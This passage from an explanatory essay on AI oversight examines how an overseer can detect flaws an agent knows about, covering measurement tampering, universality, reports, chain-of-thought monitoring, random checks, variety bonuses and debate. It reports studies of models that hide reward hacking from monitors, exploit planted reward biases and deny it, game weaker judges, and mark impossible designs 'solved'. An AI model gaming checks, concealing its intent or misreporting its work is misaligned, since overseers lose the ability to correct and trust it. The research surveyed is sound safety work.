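| Programs that may remove a diamond | Whether the diamond is still there | Better than simple methods |
| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | Whether it really makes the money or fools the auditor | Best of the methods, but far from perfect |
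| Instructions for revising a text under certain conditions | Whether the last condition holds | Better than simple methods, but well below the ceiling |
| Computer functions with a few test cases | Whether the function is correct or merely passes the tests | Worse than the simplest methods |

The ceiling is the performance of a detector trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues write in the text of their paper that no method came close to this ceiling with the diamond programs, but in their summary of the results they write that four did. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's plainer account of the work, says that no current method reliably reaches the ceiling.

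The stories directly test whether a reporter trained on easy cases will stay honest in hard ones. Some detectors trained only on the trusted stories did clearly worse than guessing, tending to rank faked profits above real ones. So a rule that works on every case people understand can be systematically wrong on the others. The result comes from one artificial dataset and a model with 1.4 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, so it shows that the failure can happen but is little evidence of how common it is.

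None of these detectors faced an agent that had learned to tamper, because people or GPT-4 wrote the deceptive cases in advance. Anyone with the code for the diamond programs could also run it and look for the diamond, so the information wasn't truly missing. The researchers withheld the answer from the detector to check its performance, which is sensible for an experiment but leaves the hardest version of the vault untested.

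The team acknowledges that looking for signs of attempted tampering also can't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. If a robber tries to hack the vault's cameras, there has been an attempt whether the AI system prevents the hack and keeps the diamond safe or the robber succeeds and the diamond is gone.

It is also unclear how many tasks have several good measurements to compare. The team's example is an AI system that runs a power plant, where the overseer wants to know that the plant is generating electricity and that the system isn't buying it elsewhere or hacking the meters. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objects that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. The objection is probably too broad for physical results such as electricity, which many independent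 instruments can measure. It is much stronger for a research plan or a piece of advice, where the result may take years to appear and no instrument measures it.

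## Judgements that rest on patterns nobody can explain

An overseer can see everything the agent sees and still have worse judgement than the agent. An experienced nurse and a new one may look at the same patient and charts, and only the experienced one senses that something is wrong. She may be right without being able to say why. An agent trained on millions of past cases could have the same kind of advantage over its overseer.

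Christiano's examples of such intuitions include the sense that somebody dislikes you, that some code will be hard to maintain, and that one tower of cards is more stable than another. People can often give little justification for these intuitions beyond a good track record.

He told Dai that an agent can learn complicated regularities from its training data and that asking it for hints isn't enough to expose them. Suppose an agent judges from a photograph whether a bridge cable is sound, using 1,000 faint, independent cues that each multiply or divide the odds by 1.01. If 600 cues are favourable and 400 unfavourable, even odds become $1.01^{200}$, or about 7.3 to 1, which is 88% confidence. An overseer that learns of ten favourable cues reaches only 52%. The agent would have to convey all thousand, and in a real network most of them would have no name.

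Dai guessed that the overseer was at a disadvantage because the agent learns from every training case, while the overseer starts each evaluation with the same knowledge. The overseer could look at the training data too. Christiano agreed that this makes the problem less hopeless, though the overseer might learn less from the data than the agent did, as in the network example.

### Ramanujan and linear regression

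The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and others have since proved almost all of them. He often couldn't explain how he found them. In one puzzle he heard, a street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, and the solver must find the house where the numbers to its left have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, where each side adds up to 20,706. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction (a fraction with further fractions nested in its denominator) that solved the whole class of such puzzles. When asked how, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

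In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu imagines an AI theorem prover that relies on intuition, as Ramanujan did. HCH is an idealized overseer based on iterated amplification. A person answers a question by passing parts of it to helpers, who can do the same with helpers of their own, and everyone has to put their reasoning into words. Zhu accepts that such an overseer could verify the prover's results, as later mathematicians did with Ramanujan's. But Zhu knows of no mathematician since who has reasoned in Ramanujan's style, and doubts that spelled-out steps could reproduce the intuition.

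When a prover finds theorems by an intuition nobody can explain, the lack of explanation hardly matters, because a proof shows that the result is true. Christiano allows an overseer to use an intuition "because it works". The difficulty starts when the same intuition also suggests facts that nobody can check. For example, people might come to trust the prover because its theorems are correct, and then ask it whether a new cipher is safe. Its answer may be well founded, but no short proof can back it up.

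Christiano contrasts this with linear regression, the standard method of fitting a weighted sum to data. A regression on house sales might give

$$\text{price} = 50{,}000 + 3{,}000 \times \text{area} - 2{,}000 \times \text{age}.$$

A computer finds these three numbers much more easily than a person could by hand, but Christiano thinks that linear regression probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. The formula adds 3,000 for each extra square metre, and it contains no other information about area. A neural network that predicts prices might also calculate, as an intermediate step, something that tracks whether a neighbourhood is about to decline, but it would output only the price.

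"Probably" seems the right word, because a regression on 10,000 overlapping variables would be hard for anyone to understand. But it would have no intermediate quantities whose meaning the user had to guess.

### What a million correct answers prove

A long record of success seems like the natural reason to trust an intuition that nobody can explain. But consider two hypotheses about the theorem prover. Under the first, its statements are true everywhere. Under the second, they are true only where people can check them. Suppose an overseer starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the first, and then checks a million statements and finds them all correct. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so by Bayes' rule

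$$\text{new odds} = \frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1^{1{,}000{,}000}}{1^{1{,}000{,}000}} = \frac{9}{1}.$$

The million checks have not changed the odds, but they are still excellent evidence against ordinary unreliability. A prover that was right 99.9% of the time and made its mistakes at random would have less than one chance in $10^{434}$ of passing them all.

The overseer could learn more from statements that were uncheckable when the prover made them but can be checked later. If the second hypothesis predicts that half of these are false, ten correct ones in a row would raise the odds from 9:1 to 9,216:1. This method can't test claims that never become checkable.

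Barnes (2021) describes the same difficulty with photographs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Every husky in a set of training pictures is standing on snow. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the labels perfectly, and so does "a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky". The two rules give different answers for huskies on grass, which the training data doesn't contain. A person would choose the first rule because it is more sensible, but a neural network's built-in biases probably don't favour it.

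Barnes would therefore have people judge how plausible the rules are, so the rules must be in a form that people can understand. Written instructions for recognizing dogs may not work as well as unconscious pattern recognition. A blind person labelling the pictures from text alone would need directions for calculating edges pixel by pixel. Pictures could help sighted people recognize dogs, but it is much less clear what would help anyone understand what a network has learned about how proteins fold.

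Christiano answered the trust problem by saying that the overseer can rely on the general hypothesis as long as it started out more probable than the narrow one. Dai objected that the narrow one could then have a probability of almost 50%. This didn't seem safe to him, especially in a scheme like iterated amplification, which has to rely on such probabilities many times.

The table gives the chance that every one of several systems is true everywhere, if the systems are independent:

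| Chance for each system | All of 10 systems | All of 100 systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The odds depend heavily on whether the bets are independent. Asking one system 10,000 questions is a single bet on that system, so the chance that it is true everywhere stays at 90%. Each new generation of agents is another bet, but perhaps not an independent one, since developers would train the generations in similar ways. If the generations were either all sound or all unsound, the chance would still be 90%.

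Christiano asked in reply where the 50% came from. He added that a system whose statements are true only where people check them is probably not catastrophic. It becomes catastrophic if it optimizes to push the overall process off course, for example by telling the truth to earn trust that it will later exploit. A classifier that confuses huskies with snow will make mistakes on grass, but those mistakes aren't directed at any goal.

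The reply reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it. An aimless error about a drug or a bridge can still kill people, and an overseer that uses false statements to score plans will reward some bad ones. The checked answers also can't rule out the exploitative system. Suppose it makes up a hundredth of the narrow hypothesis's probability, or 0.1% overall. A million correct answers leave that figure unchanged too, and across 100 independent systems the chance that at least one is exploitative is 9.5%. Whether Christiano or Dai is right then depends largely on how improbable such systems are to begin with, which can't be estimated from the record of correct answers.

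### Knowing everything the agent knows

The overseer can't distinguish these hypotheses from the agent's answers alone, so it has to find out how the agent produced them. Christiano uses the term "universality" for the requirement that an overseer's reasoning include all the knowledge in the agent's computation. A universal overseer would meet the condition in the reassuring argument for well-informed overseers.

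*Towards formalizing universality* expresses this through the trust of an outside observer. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the observer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}_B$ for the overseer's and $\mathbb{E}_A$ for those that someone might ascribe to the agent's computation. For every bounded quantity $X$, and almost any information $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs, the definition requires

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_B, \mathbb{E}_A)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_B[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_B, \mathbb{E}_A)\big].$$

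If the observer learns that the overseer puts the chance of a cable failing at 30% and the agent's computation gives 80%, the observer must settle on 30%. That makes sense only if the overseer has already taken into account whatever produced the 80%.

The overseer has to pass this test for every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. A chess program may contain no statement about what a pawn is worth, but someone could infer from its moves that it values a pawn at three tempi (the time three moves take). A way of ascribing beliefs is unreasonable if it involves doing the difficult reasoning that the beliefs depend on.

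The definition also requires the overseer to know whatever the observer knows, because the observer must trust the overseer on everything. Christiano would like to remove this side effect. For example, a debate judged by Alice cannot be universal from the point of view of someone who believes Alice is missing a fact. Since the test concerns trust, passing it would give the observer good reason to expect no deception, but no guarantee.

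Christiano tries the idea on a computation that resembles machine learning. It searches for a program that correctly answers a set of old questions, then uses that program to answer new ones. His examples differ in what the program does.

In "Modeling", the program simulates physics. Suppose it predicts whether a door will open by simulating every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob. One could say that the computation has extensive beliefs about Alice and Bob, such as that Alice is angry, although it represents only atoms. The overseer can confirm the physics by running it on the old questions. To learn about Alice, the overseer also needs a "bridging" hypothesis, which links arrangements of atoms to facts about people. A good one would explain things the overseer can see, such as why the simulated Alice slams the door. Christiano hopes that this hypothesis is not much harder to find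 than the physics, because physics that explains facts about people must already encode part of the link.

"Alien reasoning" is less familiar. A program forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a large table of numbers. Each row and column corresponds to some uncertain property of the world, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ stands for the probability that properties $i$ and $j$ both hold. The entries have to respect known facts. If $i$ and $j$ together imply $k$, for instance, then

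$$A(i,j) \le A(i,k),$$

because $i$ and $k$ both hold whenever $i$ and $j$ do. Among all the tables that meet such constraints, the program chooses the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table. It then reports the entry in the top left corner as its forecast.

The table is symmetric, so with 1,000 properties it has 500,500 different entries, and the user sees one. If the forecasts are good, the other entries may also contain accurate beliefs. But nobody has labelled the rows, so the overseer has to work out what they refer to and whether to trust them.

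An argument for why the method works would help, but Christiano doesn't think the overseer can count on having one. The argument might be much harder to find than the method, and a comprehensible version might be far longer than the program. Some good methods may have no clean argument for them. Without one, the overseer would have to infer from the program's success that the whole table describes the world.

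The trust problem returns here because the success has two possible explanations. Tables built in this way may happen to give good forecasts, or the real world may tend to fit such tables, which would explain both the good forecasts and the constraints. Christiano hopes that a careful Bayesian would prefer the second explanation, because it is simpler, in exactly those cases where people would accept it on reflection. He calls the discussion speculative and has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covers it. Even if the preference is right, the odds favouring the second explanation may be only 9 to 1, which is the situation Dai was worried about.

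### Whether understanding costs too much

In comments beneath *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Dai guessed that the overseer would have to reverse-engineer the theorem prover, working out how and why it succeeds and then reproducing its reasoning. Christiano wants an overseer to need only a constant multiple of the resources used by the computation it oversees. If that multiple were ten, overseeing a million-step computation would take ten million steps. Dai thought the resources needed could easily grow much faster than the computation. If they grew with the square of the number of steps, overseeing the same computation would take a trillion steps. Understanding the prover might also require new theory, such as a good account of logical uncertainty.

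Dai also concluded that safe training would be too slow to compete if the overseer had to understand everything the model does. Machine learning usually improves a model through many small adjustments, so an overseer who guided them with full understanding would in effect be writing a program by hand, by changing an existing one a little at a time. Other developers could let AI systems program their successors in any way they liked, which should be faster, and Dai expected even this to lose to machine learning without safety constraints.

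One commenter suggested that the overseer could label any computation it can't understand within its budget as problematic. Like refusing actions one doesn't understand, this gives up whatever value the unexplained judgement had. Christiano illustrates that loss with an imaginary company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, its customers would lose patience, and its research would stop.

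Christiano replied to the reverse-engineering objection that the overseer must learn what information the model has, which requires less than a full understanding of how the model works. He gave the example of linear regression, where a user can let the computer fit the weights instead of designing the formula by hand and still miss none of the information in the formula. Dai had wondered whether it would be enough to ensure that the model isn't doing anything malign. Christiano's requirement is broader because it covers all the information the model has, whether or not it bears on anyone's intentions.

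The reply shows that the two kinds of understanding can be separated, but linear regression is about the easiest case. With the alien forecaster, the overseer wouldn't need to know why a large determinant leads to good forecasts, but it would still have to find out what the rows mean. With a prover like Ramanujan, it isn't clear how to separate the facts from the method, because knowing which approach will solve a new problem seems to be a large part of both.

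*Towards formalizing universality* describes practical versions in which the overseer can use the agent's computation as a hint, either by inspecting the network's internal activity or by training alongside the agent with shared weights. Christiano doubts that any of these versions would be universal without further ideas. He later wrote that there is probably some knowledge that iterated amplification would never produce.

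Inspecting the finished agent may also fail to reveal the reasons for its outputs. In *nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger (2019) imagines replacing a system that deceives its programmers with a lookup table that lists the system's output for every input. The table takes the same deceptive actions, but it does no reasoning, so an inspector would find no hidden beliefs in it. Real AI systems aren't giant lookup tables, but training can store the results of a long search in a network that doesn't repeat the search, particularly when a powerful system trains a simpler one. The reasons for an output may then lie only in the training process.

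Hubinger thinks a definition could deal with this fairly easily by also counting the beliefs of whatever helped to create the agent. Christiano likewise suggests applying universality to the whole process, including the selection of the agent. This would be much harder in practice, because training a large model takes vastly more computation than producing any one of its answers. But the overseer could spread the extra computation over all the answers the model goes on to give.

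## Proposed remedies, tried on the examples

An overseer that can't learn everything the agent knows might still remove the agent's incentive to produce undetectable flaws. Researchers have suggested reading the agent's computation, checking its work at random, rewarding it for explanations and for variety, and rewarding a rival for finding faults. The invented examples are good tests of these remedies because one can often calculate how each remedy would change the agent's incentives.

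### Paying for a report

Christiano suggested that the agent submit a report along with its output. The list of a novel's sources that Taylor and colleagues suggest is one such report. Because an honest list would cost a plagiarist its score, the overseer also pays for the information:

$$\text{reward} = B + \lambda \cdot \text{Info}.$$

$B$ is the output's score once the overseer has read the report, Info measures how much the report tells the overseer, and $\lambda$ is the price of information. With some invented values, the agent has three options:

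| What the agent does | $B$ | Info | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes an original novel, with nothing to report | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Copies a novel and hides the source | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Copies a novel and names the source | 0.1 | 1 | $0.1 + \lambda$ |

The agent does best by copying a book, hiding the source if $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and admitting it if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. Original work is never the best option, because a hidden copy always scores 0.2 higher. When $\lambda$ is above 0.8, the overseer can at least recognize the copy and reject it, but still doesn't get the novel they wanted.

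In the cat picture example, a large reward $\lambda$ for disclosure makes matters worse. Suppose a clean picture scores 1 and a picture with a disclosed message scores 0 before the reward is added. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent gets the highest total score by hiding a message and then disclosing it.

The conflict arises because one agent earns both rewards. Taylor and colleagues describe the goal as an action that scores well given the reporting mechanism, and a report that is informative given the action. To pursue this, one component could write the novel and earn only $B$, while another writes the report and earns only Info. The reporter then loses nothing by exposing a copy. If it exposes a share $q$ of copies, copying earns $0.9 - 0.8q$ on average. Original work earns 0.7, so it is the better choice once $q$ is above 25%, even if the reporter misses most copies. Keeping $q$ that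 high is difficult because training the writer will favour whatever kinds of copying the reporter misses.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model with a combined reward of this type. The model writes a mathematical proof and then assesses it. A second model, the verifier, gives the proof a score between 0 and 1. The verifier's score has a weight of 0.76 in the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment has a weight of 0.24. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the verifier, so their formula gives these rewards if the written part of the assessment gets full marks:

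| Proof | Model calls it correct | Model calls it fatally flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, and the verifier accepts it | 1 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed, and the verifier sees this | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed, but the verifier accepts it | 1 | 0.76 |

The model gains 0.24 by admitting a flaw that the verifier finds and loses 0.24 by admitting one that the verifier misses. This works well for teaching a model to notice ordinary mistakes, and the finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a famously hard undergraduate math competition. But it also gives the model a higher score for not admitting flaws that the verifier can't detect.

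Rewarding a model for criticism can also lead it to invent flaws. A verifier rewarded only for giving the right score can correctly mark down a bad proof while describing errors that aren't there. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real, and the quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. A reward for Info would need similar protection, or the agent could earn it by confessing to things it hadn't done.

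In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposes rewarding the agent only for information that is new to the overseer, and having the overseer remember it. The overseer scores the output before reading the report. The first time the agent uses a trick, it earns 0.9 for the copy plus $\lambda$ for the explanation. The second time, the overseer recognizes the trick and the copy earns 0.1. Once the agent has used up its tricks, original work is its best option.

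This works only if an explanation of one trick helps the overseer catch others. The title of a copied book exposes only one copy, and the agent could offer millions more titles. An explanation of how the agent rewords books would be more useful, because the overseer could use it to build a better search tool. In the oracle game, no explanation would help, because the overseer already knows that cheats have the form $O(zxx)$ but can't find $z$. Saunders also points out that an agent may learn a trick well before it can explain it, and the overseer couldn't tell when this happened.

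The form a report should take is also unclear. A list of sources can expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and a questionnaire covering both would miss the "third offence" that worries Taylor and colleagues. A report in ordinary prose could describe any flaw, but only if the agent can explain it in words the overseer understands.

Another possible remedy is for the agent to hand over a working tool, which the overseer could use without needing an explanation. Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes an experiment in which an agent has to remove a sensitive fact from some data but also has an incentive to hide the fact there. The agent trains its own decoder to recover the fact, and the decoder serves as the report. The agent can add noise to the overseer's copy of the decoder, so the amount of noise it chooses to add measures its honesty.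 In the cat picture example, though, the agent has no decoder to hand over, because only the recipient holds the private key.

### Reading the agent's computation

If the overseer could read the computation that produced the output, it wouldn't have to rely on a report. It could see which book the agent reworded, which questions the agent asked the oracle, and which message the agent encrypted. It could also tell a copied text from an identical one that the agent wrote independently, which is impossible from the text alone.

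No method can do this for every possible program. Cryptographers have found ways to scramble a program so that it still works but its code reveals very little. The usual guarantee is that if two programs have the same length and always produce the same outputs, no feasible test can tell which one was scrambled, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. So if one program rewords a stored book and another arrives at the same text independently, the scrambled code won't reveal which method it uses.

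This rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that real systems are unreadable, because nobody scrambles neural networks on purpose. However, training can have a similar effect if the overseer punishes what it reads. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Baker and colleagues used a second model to watch for reward hacking in a model's written reasoning. When training applied too much pressure, the monitored model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent.

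Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many current models produce before answering. It is the easiest part of the computation to read, but it may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier tests of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so even the model with the highest rate failed to mention about one decisive hint in ten.

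These rates may make the reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses hints such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours an answer. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that checking only whether the text mentions it can mislead.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines a case closer to an undetectable flaw. A model must repair a faulty program and earns a reward if the program passes some visible tests. It can cheat by writing a table of the answers to those tests while its reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug. An overseer that trusted this reasoning would be worse off than one that hadn't read it, although inspecting the code would reveal the cheating.

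A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that models often reveal a hack in their reasoning when it takes many steps to work out, but often don't when it is more direct. In the thought experiments the cheat is usually the shorter route, so the model's reasoning may not reveal it. Cheating in the oracle game, for example, takes only a single question, which the model may not need to work out in writing.

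The overseer could look at the network's internal activity instead. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that act on a fact, such as the user's gender, but won't state it. It reports that the internal activity carried strong signals of the user's gender even while a model was refusing to answer. However, the study's auditors received information about the secret in advance, which an overseer worried about an unforeseen offence would not have.

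In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) combine this remedy with the separate reporter. They add a small set of extra parameters to a model and switch them on only after the model has answered. The model then reviews its answer and can draw on the internal activity that produced it. Because these parameters are off while the model writes its answer, training them can't change that answer.

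They tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. One of these biases gives answers a higher reward if they mention the populations of countries. Outsiders can't tell that such a remark is an exploit, because they haven't heard of the bias.

| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean answers passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
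| The model itself | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary version of the same model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the extra parameters | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The reviewer often named the exact bias, which is good evidence that it used knowledge from inside the model. It did almost as well, detecting 96.3%, when its training examples came from the exploiting model and left out every topic related to reward hacking.

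But half of the answers in the test contained exploits. If only one answer in 1,000 did, about 98% of the reviewer's alarms would be false. Researchers had also planted the biases, and Wen and colleagues had found that a probe trained to detect planted flaws can do badly on flaws that arise in training. Testing the reviewer on models like theirs would be more informative.

### Rare checks and large penalties

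Random checks don't require any help from the agent. Saunders proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, and quotes Jeremy Bentham's argument from 1789 that punishment must increase as it becomes less certain. Let $p$ be the chance of catching a copy and $K$ the penalty. If copying is worth 0.9 and honest work 0.7, honesty pays better when

$$0.9(1-p) - pK < 0.7, \quad\text{that is, when } K > \frac{0.2}{p} - 0.9.$$

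Suppose the overseer compares each novel with 100 books chosen at random from a library of 10,000,000. The chance of catching a copy is 1 in 100,000, so the penalty has to be about 20,000. The same reasoning gives very different penalties for other examples:

| Example | Random check | Chance of catching a cheat | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock in place of a sandwich | A colleague visits the room on one day in 100 | 1 in 100 | 99 |
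| Copied novel | Compare with 100 of 10,000,000 books | 1 in 100,000 | About 20,000 |
| Oracle game with a 10-bit task | Try one value of $z$ | 1 in $2^{80}$ | About $5 \times 10^{23}$ |

The sandwich row assumes that the agent gets 1 for a successful trick and 0 for admitting failure. In the last row, an honest agent that may ask 1,000 questions scores 0.62 on average, while a cheating agent scores 1.

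Checks work best where someone can inspect the result in person. A visitor can distinguish the sandwich from the picture even though a camera can't, and a penalty of 99 is large but not unreasonable. In the oracle game, the method works only in theory, under Saunders's assumption that the agent understands the rule and responds to its expected reward.

An agent that learns from experience may never discover the penalty. If it copied 10,000 novels during training, the overseer would have a 90% chance of catching none of them. To estimate the average reward for copying to within about 0.1, the agent would need about 400,000 examples, because the rare penalty accounts for nearly all the variation in reward. In the oracle game, an agent that submitted a billion cheats a second would wait an average of 38 million years for its first penalty.

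The designers could speed this up by giving the agent examples of plagiarism, each with the reward it would receive on average. The agent would then learn to avoid those kinds of plagiarism, but might not learn to avoid others. The designers could also explain the rule to the agent and let it look up the penalty for a particular output. This might work for a system that plans with an explicit estimate of its reward, but ordinary reinforcement learning does not reliably produce such a system.

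The penalties also distort the choices of honest authors. Saunders imagines an agent deciding whether to analyse Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. So many people have written about Shakespeare that a new essay may accidentally resemble an old one. With a penalty of 20,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of checking any particular book, each accidental resemblance lowers the expected reward by 0.2. If a Shakespeare essay is worth 0.9 but resembles two existing books, its expected reward is 0.5. If an essay about the blog post is worth only 0.6 but resembles an average of 0.1 existing books, its expected reward is 0.58, so the agent will write about the blog post.

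Saunders would correct this by basing the penalty on the actual chance of detecting each output. An essay that resembled ten books would then carry a tenth of the penalty of one that resembled a single book, so the agent's incentive would depend only on how likely its essay was to break the rule. But setting the right penalty requires knowing how many books the essay resembles, which the overseer can't find out without searching the library. Saunders suggests using a lower estimate of the detection chance, which would remove some of the distortion.

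Another difficulty is deciding what to check for. To catch unforeseen offences, Saunders considers inspecting random places in a record of the agent's memory, or giving the overseer random strings of text in case one explains the deception. The second method's chance of success is "greater than zero" but tiny, since a random string of 100 letters and spaces will match a particular explanation about once in $10^{143}$ attempts. Saunders also notes that some strings might convince the overseer that a harmless output is forbidden.

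### Rewarding variety

The bonus for varied outputs in *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* should stop the agent from settling on bad outputs that score as highly as good ones. In one standard form, the agent chooses a probability distribution $d$ over outputs to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim d}[B(y)] - k\, D(d \,\|\, q).$$

Here $q$ is a reference distribution, such as one that makes all strings equally likely. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's distribution departs from $q$, and $k$ sets how much this matters. Exactly one distribution is best, and it gives each output a probability proportional to $q(y)\,e^{B(y)/k}$. Outputs with the same score and the same reference probability are equally likely, so the agent can't favour the flawed ones among them.

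This ought to work in the oracle game. With $k = 0.087$, strings drawn from the best distribution pass the overseer's test 99% of the time, and only about one passing string in a thousand is a cheat. An agent that chose uniformly among all passing strings would earn about 0.40, while one that submitted $O(zxx)$ for random $z$ would earn about −0.21, because its strings are less varied.

But the overseer has to measure the variety, which Christiano calls the most fundamental difficulty. There are $2^{80}$ cheats, so a cheating agent's strings look as varied as an honest agent's. The overseer would have to collect over a trillion strings before it could expect a repeat. Christiano argues that training a second model to estimate how likely each output is doesn't help, because that model can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones either. It can't penalize the agent for submitting only cheats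 without also penalizing honest outputs.

The same problem affects the other examples. A plagiarist can choose from millions of books, and encrypted messages look random, so the outputs in both cases look quite varied.

One participant suggested having the agent state a probability for each bit of its output and then drawing the bit at random with that probability, which makes the variety easy to calculate. A more flexible version would build the output from reversible steps, so that anyone could run the process backwards and count the randomness used. Christiano objected that this greatly restricts what the agent can compute and may avoid the hard cases. The participants agreed that it doesn't work for the example with a one-way function, which is designed to be infeasible to run backwards.

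Even a perfect measure of variety could make things worse. The earlier example of a ten-step plan had 1,024 sound plans and a billion with a hidden mistake in the first step. If all of them look equally good, the distribution that scores best will produce a sound plan about once in a million attempts.

### Paying a critic

The overseer could instead reward a separate system for finding fault with the agent's output. This critic would not share the plagiarist's reason for silence, because it would be rewarded for naming the copied book. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person or weaker AI system decides who wins.

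A critic can be useful even if it is no cleverer than the agent. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other people found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could read a model's criticisms.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic also improves training. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the rewards rose but the share of correct answers eventually fell, because the model had learned which wrong answers the judge would accept. They then trained the same model to act as both solver and critic, rewarding the critic when the judge rejected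 the solution.

| Source of the reward | Highest share of correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is probably the more important result because nobody would know when to stop training on real tasks without an answer key.

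But the critic's reward comes from the same fallible judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words, which may prevent it from explaining a subtle flaw. They also report that a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues produced more correct answers, but that its critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

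*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tries to predict when a critic will help a judge. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, and the critic improved the judge's decisions in three of them. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of argument added little to the benefit of a single criticism. The pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

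People may make better judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but didn't improve after they questioned a single adviser who argued for one side. Results for AI judges were mixed. The human score of 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a training signal based on such judgements would contain many errors.

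### Flaws that models recognize but do not state

A critic helps only if its criticisms include the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of using a model to choose the better of two answers. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. In the second, the model wrote a criticism of each answer, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. If the first method picks better answers, the model's estimates reflect some information about flaws that its criticisms don't convey.

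Summaries showed such a gap, and it was no smaller in larger models. The gap was reversed on some artificial tasks, such as addition. The gap for summaries may not always reflect errors that the model could identify but didn't mention. For example, a model might predict a mistake from a careless writing style without being able to identify it, and even complete honesty would not enable the model to name it.

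Newer tests use flawed questions instead of flawed answers. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a problem in which 10% of a library's books are in German and, a few lines later, 20% are. They put similar contradictions and mistakes into 1,200 mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out the flaw in 4.0% of cases on its own but in 74.2% when instructed to check for errors. Some models mentioned the contradiction in their reasoning but not in their answer.

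Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, found a similar gap in engineering. They tested 12 models on designs for steel beams that would collapse under the given load and turbine disks that would burst at the given speed. In one case, the load was 30% above the beam's limit. Anthropic's Opus 5 correctly wrote that it exceeded the limit, but still supplied the requested figure and marked the problem "solved".

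Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main test, although it calculated the limit accurately in all ten separate questions. When the researchers gave it 40 new impossible designs and asked only whether each was feasible, it rejected every one. Two newer models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs without the simpler question.

The gap can therefore disappear, at least for a well-defined kind of flaw. For older models, asking the right question was often enough. But the researchers could ask about the flaw directly because they had planted it. An overseer facing an unforeseen offence wouldn't know what to ask.

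### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Sometimes the critic knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into sub-claims too hard for anyone to check. This problem, called the obfuscated arguments problem, came up naturally in experiments Barnes reported in 2020.

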